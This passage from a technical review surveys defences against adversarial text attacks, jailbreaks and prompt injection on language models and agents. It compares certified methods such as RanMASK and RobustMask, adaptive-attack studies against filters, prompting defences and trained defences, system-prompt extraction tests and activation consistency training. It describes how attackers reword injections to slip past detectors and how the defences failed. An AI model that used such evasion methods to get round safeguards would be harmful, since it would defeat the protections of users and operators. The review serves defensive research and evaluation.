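| Augmentation | 23.7 | 39.1 | 49.7 |
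| RanMASK | 42.7 | 30.0 | 45.4 |

RanMASK, which needs no word list, improved accuracy under all three attacks, but only slightly under BERT-Attack. Augmentation did better than RanMASK under two of the three. RanMASK's gain under BERT-Attack was much larger in the 2021 benchmark, at about 22 points, with BERT as the classifier and stricter limits on the attacker.

The two studies also give different results on how much a correct synonym list helps. In Zeng and colleagues' tests with BERT, SAFER used the same synonym table as TextFooler but scored 26.1%, against 47.3% for RanMASK. In the benchmark, SAFER with the attacker's list scored 46.6%, against 37.9% for RanMASK. The undefended classifier scored 5.6% in the first study and 19.1% in the second, so the attacker probably had more freedom in the first. If so, knowing the list may help mainly when the attacker faces other limits too.

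### Inserted, deleted and reordered words

RanMASK's proof relies on comparing the original and attacked texts position by position. If an attacker inserts one word at the start, every later word shifts by one place, and nearly all of them count as changed.

Text-CRS, Zhang and colleagues' method, handles these edits by treating word order separately from the embeddings. It adds a different kind of randomness for each kind of edit, and each certificate limits a different quantity.

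| Attacker's edit | Random changes to the copies | What the certificate limits |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Replaces words with listed synonyms, choosing close ones more often | How far down the lists the attacker's choices are, added over all words |
| Reordering | Shuffles words within groups | The total number of places that words move |
| Insertion | Shuffles all the words and adds noise to their embeddings | Movement of words and total change in the embeddings |
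| Deletion | Shuffles all the words and blanks some out | Movement of words and the number deleted |

The substitution certificate uses the same synonym set as SAFER, so the assumption about the attacker's list returns. The insertion certificate needs no list, and Zhang and colleagues show that it can cover all four kinds of edit. It limits the change in the embeddings to the following distance:

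radius = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here σ is the amount of noise, p₁ is the probability of the winning label and p₂ is the probability of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ is 1, p₁ is 0.95 and p₂ is 0.05, the radius is about 1.64. The defender measures an attack's total change by squaring the distance each word's embedding has moved, adding the squares and taking the square root. Four replacements that each move an embedding by 0.8 give a total of 1.6, which is just inside the radius.

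This removes the problem of the two sources for "expensive", because the proof covers a swap to "pricy" from any source if the two words are close enough in the classifier's own embedding. But many substitutes are too far away. Zhang and colleagues found that in BERT's embedding, a radius of 2 covers about 53% of swaps between a word and one of its five nearest neighbours, but only about 11% of swaps among the 50 nearest.

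Increasing the noise extends the radius but makes the text harder to classify. On IMDB, the insertion method's certified accuracy with BERT fell from 90.8% at the lowest noise level to 84.0% at the highest. These scores have no stated minimum radius, so they may include proofs that cover only very small changes.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the insertion method on texts that TextFooler had altered to fool an undefended classifier. It correctly classified and certified 78.1% of them, averaged over three datasets and two kinds of classifier, compared with 88.0% for the substitution method with its synonym list. Covering words from any source therefore lowered the result by about ten points under an attack that the list-based method was designed to resist.

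### Hiding words in search results

*RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defends search engines against attackers who alter a document to move it up the rankings. An earlier certified defence, CertDR, assumed that the defender knew the attacker's list of synonyms. RobustMask instead makes many copies of each document with random words hidden, scores each copy for relevance to the query and ranks documents by their average score. It then tries to prove that an attacker who changes a limited number of words in a lower-ranked document cannot move it into the top ten, for example.

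As with RanMASK, the developers trained the model on text with hidden words. The damage to ordinary searches was small. On MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries, they measured how near the top the first correct result appeared, with 100 meaning it always came first. The ordinary model scored 34.3, RobustMask scored 34.1 with 60% of the words hidden, and CertDR scored 31.9 despite the advantage of a known list.

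RobustMask also made attacks less successful. On another set of queries, an attack that stuffed a document with the query's words succeeded 92.9% of the time against an undefended BERT model, 33.3% when RobustMask hid 60% of the words, and 11.9% when it hid 90%. For PRADA, an attack that substitutes words, the success rate fell from 78.6% to 33.3% and 23.8% at the same two levels. Each percentage appears to come from only about 42 queries, and the main comparison of ordinary search quality omits the version that hides 90%.

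RobustMask's guarantee is less convincing. Liu and colleagues report certifying more than 20% of the top-ten candidates against changes to as much as 30% of a document. But their formula for the largest possible rise in a document's score contains an extra factor:

published limit = β × Δ / C(h, k)

Δ already gives the share of copies that show a changed word, so dividing by the number of possible copies counts the same probability twice. Suppose a document has ten words, each copy shows five, and the attacker changes three. At least one changed word appears in 91.7% of the copies. If the model gives those copies a score of 1 and all others 0, the document's average score rises from 0 to 0.917. There are 252 possible copies, so with β = 1 the published formula allows a rise of only 0.004.

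The error would make almost any lead look safe, yet Liu and colleagues left many rankings uncertified, so their software may use a different formula from the one in the paper. Removing the extra factor would correct this error, but β would remain a problem. In RobustMask, β is the average score of copies of the attacked document that show a changed word. The defender makes the proof before seeing that document, and the attacker chooses its words to make the score as high as possible. A safe proof would again have to set β to 1, which would certify fewer rankings.

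## How the defences fare when the attacker adapts to them

A certificate holds against any attack whose changes stay within its limits. For a defence without one, the only evidence is how it performed against the attacks people tried. Many of the tests so far used static attacks, which are fixed in advance. Others used general searches such as TextFooler, which respond to a model's scores but aren't tailored to the defence. An attacker can also study the defence and keep revising the attack until it succeeds, which researchers call an adaptive attack.

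*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests should assume an attacker who knows the defence's design and has plenty of computing power. Security engineers have long made the first assumption, which goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's work on military ciphers in 1883. It is sensible because many developers publish their defences, and a leaked design is much harder to replace than a leaked password.

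Attackers can also try more than once. If a defence fails on a share p of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1%, this is 63% after 100 attempts and 99.3% after 500. An attacker who learns from each failure should need fewer.

### A vote that hides the attacker's signal

A defence can score well because it disrupts one attack's search, even if it leaves the model's weaknesses in place. Li and colleagues found an example in their 2021 benchmark. SAFER and RanMASK can combine the classifier's outputs on altered copies of a text by averaging the scores or by counting each copy's predicted label as a vote. The table shows accuracy on AG News under the TextFooler attack, which was 19.1% for the undefended classifier.

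| Defence | Scores averaged | Copies vote |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8 | 78.6 |
| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | 21.5 | 68.6 |
| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | 37.9 | 47.9 |

Suppose a classifier gives the correct label an average score of 0.90 over 100 copies, and a word swap lowers that to 0.84. With averaging, TextFooler keeps the swap because the score fell. With voting, all 100 copies may still choose the correct label, so the vote for that label stays at 100%. If no substitute for a word changes the vote, TextFooler leaves that word unchanged.

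The RanMASK results support this explanation. Hiding 5% of a 44-word news item removes only about two words, so the copies nearly always get the same label and the attacker learns little from the votes. This version is barely better than no defence when it averages scores, but switching to voting adds 47 points. When RanMASK hides 90% of the words, the copies get different labels more often, the vote shares change with each swap, and voting adds only ten points.

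Voting makes an attack harder for someone who can see only the votes, but altered texts that would fool the classifier may still exist. An attacker with a private copy of the model could look for them using its scores. Li and colleagues did not test this kind of attack. They recommended averaging scores in future comparisons because researchers lacked effective attacks on voting.

### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

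Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For each defence, they chose the attack method they thought most likely to work: following the model's gradients, training another model to write attacks, running an evolutionary search, or asking people to write them. More than 500 people took part in an online competition to do this. The attackers' access ranged from full knowledge of the model to seeing only its answers. The researchers checked successful attacks by hand to rule out scoring errors.

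The reported success rates of earlier attacks were near zero against most of the 12 defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

| Defence | Type | Protected model retrained? | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | No | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | No | Above 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | No | 96% to 98% |
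| Circuit Breakers | Training | Yes | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Yes | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training | Yes | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filtering | No | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Filtering | No | 71% |
| DataSentinel | Hidden test | No | Every case tested |
| MELON | Hidden test | No | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a prompt that its developers tuned against known jailbreaks. Static attacks succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from a reported 2% under static attacks to 96% under adaptive ones.

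The filters are separate classifiers that inspect text before or after the main model handles it. All but Model Armor, a Google product whose design is not public, are small models trained on a mixture of ordinary prompts and known attacks. DataSentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's and checks whether the agent takes the same actions. The attacker's success rate rose by 19 points when the attacker had full knowledge of MELON, which suggests how much of its protection came from secrecy.

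Neither retraining the protected model nor leaving it unchanged gave a clear advantage in these tests. PIGuard's 71% is the lowest figure among the filters, but Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by their results. They followed each defence's original test procedure, so the tasks differed, and the attacks differed too. In the automated tests of the filters, the attacker also saw each filter's confidence score, which a real service might hide.

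Human competitors found successful attacks in every setting they tried, including 265 against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching. On a selected set of cases, the competitors together succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. This compares hundreds of people with one program, but it still means that withstanding an automated search is limited evidence that a defence is safe.

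The defences varied more in their designs than in their reasons for failing. The prompting defences did not noticeably change which types of attack worked. Many injections that got past the filters looked like ordinary office messages, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block legitimate text. Nasr and colleagues say the trained defences failed because they were trained on fixed or weak attacks. Based on research on images, they make an exception for training that searches for new attacks against the model as it learns, though they say this protects only against the types of attack included in the search. SecPO, the 2026 method that restores this search in training against prompt injection, was not among the 12 defences.

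Zhan and colleagues had earlier reached a similar conclusion about agents in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025), where they bypassed all eight defences they tested.

### Trained and untrained defences on the same tasks

He and colleagues, who built RETA, compared seven existing defences on the same models and tasks. They used the AgentDojo tasks and attacks from RETA's own tests: five static attacks and six adaptive ones based only on the agent's behaviour.

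For each defence, He and colleagues compared the highest success rate of any static attack with the highest of any adaptive attack. Averaged over the seven defences, the adaptive rate was 41.8% on Qwen3-4B, up from 21.7% for static attacks, and 11.5 percentage points higher than the static rate on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the attack success rates as percentages.

| Defence | Worst static attack, Qwen | Worst adaptive attack, Qwen | Average adaptive attack, Qwen | Average adaptive attack, Llama |
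|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 57.5 | 32.1 | 14.2 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 4.5 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 5.0 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5 | 27.5 | 16.3 | 7.1 |
| MELON | 6.0 | 30.0 | 20.8 | 14.6 |
| PromptGuard | 31.2 | 57.5 | 27.9 | 13.8 |
| DataSentinel | 33.6 | 50.0 | 27.9 | 16.7 |
| Spotlighting | 45.7 | 52.5 | 28.3 | 12.5 |
| PIGuard | 5.7 | 50.0 | 33.8 | 18.8 |

Performance against static attacks poorly predicted performance against adaptive ones. PIGuard did almost as well as Meta-SecAlign against static attacks, but against adaptive attacks it did no better on average than no defence. Prompt Sandwiching was mediocre against static attacks but came second against adaptive ones.

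Some of the overall rise is unrelated to the defences. The static tests used 420 cases, while the adaptive tests used 40 that He and colleagues picked because the undefended model was already vulnerable to them. Even with no defence, the worst result on Qwen rose by 11.3 points. Roughly half of the 20-point average rise could therefore come from harder cases or generally stronger attacks, rather than from attackers finding flaws in particular defences.

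Meta-SecAlign, the only one of the seven defences that retrains the protected model, has the lowest average attack success rate on both models. This is the best evidence here for training, but the lead over Prompt Sandwiching, which just repeats the user's request, is small. On Qwen, the six adaptive attacks succeeded 30 times in 240 attempts against Meta-SecAlign and 39 times against Prompt Sandwiching. That difference could easily be chance, and one defence can't represent all trained defences.

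The adaptive attacks also seem to have been fairly weak. In each of the 40 cases, at least one simple, fixed attack had already succeeded against the undefended model. The evolutionary search, the most successful adaptive attack, succeeded in only 57.5% of these cases on undefended Qwen, missing 17 that a fixed attack could win. This helps explain why its success rate against Meta-SecAlign was 25% here and 96% in Nasr and colleagues' tests, although the two studies also used different cases. Training may slow down a moderate attacker without stopping a strong one.

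He and colleagues trace the failures to a feature that the defences share, which is that each decides whether a piece of text looks or behaves like a known injection. Let φ(d) be the features of a text d that the defence examines, and B the set of features that it blocks. The attacker needs a new text d′ such that:

d′ has the same effect on the agent as d, and φ(d′) is not in B

There are usually many ways to word a request, so a search has a good chance of finding one outside B. In a trained model, B is built into the weights instead of a separate filter, but the attacker still has to find a wording outside it. This explanation fits the results, though He and colleagues have a reason to favour it, because RETA trains an agent to check its planned actions against the user's request.

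### PromptArmor under an automated search

Neither of these comparisons includes PromptArmor. Shi and colleagues tested it themselves with AgentVigil, an automated method that generates attack templates and improves them based on which ones succeed. They ran AgentVigil once against an undefended GPT-4.1 agent and once against the same agent with PromptArmor. They then tried the five most successful templates from each run on both agents.

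| Agent attacked during the search | Attack success, undefended agent | Attack success, PromptArmor | Injections PromptArmor missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 70.5% | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| With PromptArmor | 37.0% | 0.3% | 2.3% |

PromptArmor held up well, but the search adapted poorly to it. PromptArmor missed fewer of the templates found by attacking it than of the others, although they should have been harder for it to detect. They also worked only about half as well as the others on the undefended agent. Good templates may not exist, but it is at least as likely that the search received too little useful feedback to find them, since almost every attempt failed.

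The attacker was also more limited than the ones Nasr and colleagues used. Shi and colleagues looked for a few templates that would work across many tasks. A stronger test would search separately for each task and add human attackers. The result is good evidence that PromptArmor resists this kind of automated attack, but it doesn't show how PromptArmor would do against a person who had read its prompt.

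PromptArmor's effectiveness depends on its guardrail model, even under static attacks. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) ran PromptArmor with Qwen3-8B as the guardrail. It flagged only 21% to 32% of injected prompts on three benchmarks. The removal step then nearly always failed because the guardrail paraphrased the injected text instead of copying it, so the software could not find it in the data. PromptArmor's results with GPT-4.1 therefore don't carry over to a small guardrail model, and an attacker facing one may not need to adapt.

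### Checking what leaves the model

A different kind of defence checks the model's answer instead of the incoming text. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, including a login token, into the hidden instructions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second copy of Gemini tried to extract them. It made ten attempts per round, received the answers, and used the most successful attempts to plan the next round. Gemini's built-in safety filters were off.

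Most of the defences looked strong at first. One defence, which placed security rules both before and after the other instructions, allowed only one minor leak in 250 attempts. Deep and colleagues then continued each test until the attacker obtained nearly everything or reached 500 rounds.

| Defence | Round of the first near-complete leak |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's message with fixed patterns and a language model | 39 |
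| Adding rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Marking the user's message as data | 84 |
| Ranking the hidden instructions above the user's message | 247 |
| Placing security rules at the start and end | 277 |
| Blocking answers that contain text from the hidden instructions | None in 500 |

None of these defences retrained Gemini, yet they differed widely in strength. The failures usually came suddenly, after long periods with few or no leaks, so a short test would have missed them.

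The last defence in the table, output filtering, runs in ordinary application code outside the model. Deep and colleagues tested it alone and combined with all the other defences, and report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, though the six runs of 5,000 attacks they describe would total 30,000. Without the output filter, the combined defence allowed 23 minor leaks in 5,000 attacks, none of which revealed a secret.

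The perfect score shows only that the attacker never got a secret's exact words past the filter. The filter and the scoring method both search for exact text, so an answer that paraphrased a secret or wrote it in code could pass through the filter and still count as safe. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems and which they recommend in the paper.

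Output filtering still has an advantage over the other defences in the test, because it applies a fixed rule in separate software and persuading the model has no effect on that rule. Such a rule is possible because the defender knows exactly what to protect. A bank could similarly allow an agent to send money only to accounts that the customer has already approved. It is much harder to write an exact rule against harmful advice or a misleading summary. Deep and colleagues' simplest recommendation is to keep secrets out of the model's instructions, which avoids the need for a filter.

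### Training the model's internal state

Among retrained models, those trained with activation consistency training (ACT) have the best results against adaptive attacks. Irpan and colleagues proposed it as a jailbreak defence in 2025, and Shah and colleagues extended it to prompt injection and to models that write out their reasoning before answering.

ACT uses pairs of prompts. For jailbreaks, one prompt makes a forbidden request plainly and the other disguises it, for example as part of a lesson. The wording differs, but both prompts end with the same few markers, typically about six tokens, that open the model's turn to speak. Training makes the model's internal numbers at those markers the same for both prompts:

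loss = the sum, over all layers and shared tokens, of ‖h(disguised prompt) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²

Here h stands for the internal numbers of the model being trained, and h₀ for those of the original model. If two of the numbers are (2, 1) for the plain prompt and (3, −1) for the disguised one, their squared differences add 1² + 2² = 5 to the loss. The original model would normally refuse the plain request, so the trained model should refuse the disguised one too. For prompt injection, the plain prompt is the user's task without the injected instruction.

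Shah and colleagues trained a new attacking model against each defended model. The attacker had 40 attempts at each forbidden request and eight at each injection, and an attack counted as successful if any attempt worked. The attacker had access to the defended model's answers but not its gradients. The goal of the injection attacks was to make the answer begin with a particular word. The table gives success rates as percentages, and its static column averages the rates for four attack types.

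| Model | Adaptive jailbreak, no defence | Adaptive jailbreak, ACT | Static injection, ACT | Adaptive injection, no defence | Adaptive injection, ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 14 | 0.2 | 100 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 0 | 0.7 | 96.3 | 59.3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97 | 0 | 34.2 | 90.9 | 49.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94 | 1 | 39.3 | 100 | 37.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 88 | 33 | 2.0 | 100 | 96.3 |

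The attackers nearly always beat the undefended models, so their failures against ACT are better evidence that the defence works than the failures of the searches in He and colleagues' comparison. ACT worked very well against jailbreaks on four of the five models. It helped against injections on four models but still failed at least 37% of the time, and it gave Gemma almost no protection.

The difference may arise partly because a model can stop a jailbreak just by refusing. A model facing an injection still has to do the user's task, so it must separate two instructions in the same prompt. The jailbreak attackers also started from examples made with PAIR, the method used to make ACT's own jailbreak training examples. Many of their attempts may therefore have used kinds of disguise that the model had already been trained on. Attackers starting from different kinds of examples would give a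 better test.

How a model is retrained affects how well it resists adaptive attacks. Shah and colleagues also trained models on the same pairs to reproduce the original model's answer to the plain prompt, including its reasoning. On Qwen3-8B, adaptive jailbreaks succeeded 30% of the time against this version and never against ACT. Injections succeeded 94.4% of the time against this version and 59.3% against ACT. In another test, they replaced the models' reasoning with text stating a decision to comply with a forbidden request. The ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, while the other version of most models complied. However, ACT's jailbreak protection reduces some general ability, lowering scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by about three to eight points.

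### What retraining changes and what it does not

These results don't show that either trained defences or those that leave the model unchanged are generally better. Strong attackers beat both kinds in Nasr and colleagues' tests. Results also varied widely within each kind. ACT stopped nearly all adaptive jailbreaks on four models, while Circuit Breakers, another trained defence, stopped none, although the attackers and models were different. Among the defences that left Gemini unchanged, screening the user's message failed after 39 rounds, while output filtering never let the exact text through.

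Retraining can change how the model represents a request before it starts to answer, which no outside filter can do. The defender can also search for new attacks during retraining. An outside rule or filter is usually easier to replace than a trained model, but replacing it helps little if the new version has the same weakness.

Defences seem more vulnerable to rewording when they have to recognise an attack. This would explain why prompts, filters and trained models failed in similar ways, and why a check on the final answer did better. PromptArmor is the main evidence against this explanation, since it recognises injections and survived its adaptive test. Either a capable language model recognises injections well enough to make rewording very difficult, or the test's search for a successful attack was too weak. The present results can't show which is true.

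### A test that would separate the two causes

Researchers could build four defences around the same agent, so that retraining and attack recognition vary independently:

| | Looks for signs of an attack in the text | Checks the planned action |
|---|---|---|
| **Retrains the agent's model** | Meta-SecAlign | RETA |
| **Leaves the agent's model unchanged** | PromptArmor | A fixed rule in application code that limits the allowed actions |

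If the defences in the right-hand column do better in both rows, having to recognise attacks is the main weakness. If those in the top row do better in both columns, retraining matters more. The division isn't perfect, because RETA also has the model point out suspicious text. Adding SecPO would show whether a search during training can make up for having to recognise attacks.

The attackers should know how each defence works and have the same budget of time, computing power and attempts against each defence, with some of that budget reserved for human attackers. Before testing any defence, they should show that they can beat the undefended agent nearly every time. The results should give the attackers' success rate after one, ten, 100 and 1,000 attempts per task, because a defence that delays an attacker may still be useful where the service can block repeated attempts. About 200 tasks per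 defence would be enough to distinguish a 10% success rate from a 20% one fairly reliably.

The choice of tasks matters as much as their number. He et al. left out defences that plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because existing benchmarks can't compare them fairly with other defences. In some tasks, planning first makes the injection irrelevant, and in others it stops the agent from using information it needs. The test should therefore use tasks the agent can complete only by acting on what it reads, such as paying the amount shown on an invoice. It should count how many the agent completes correctly with and without an attack.
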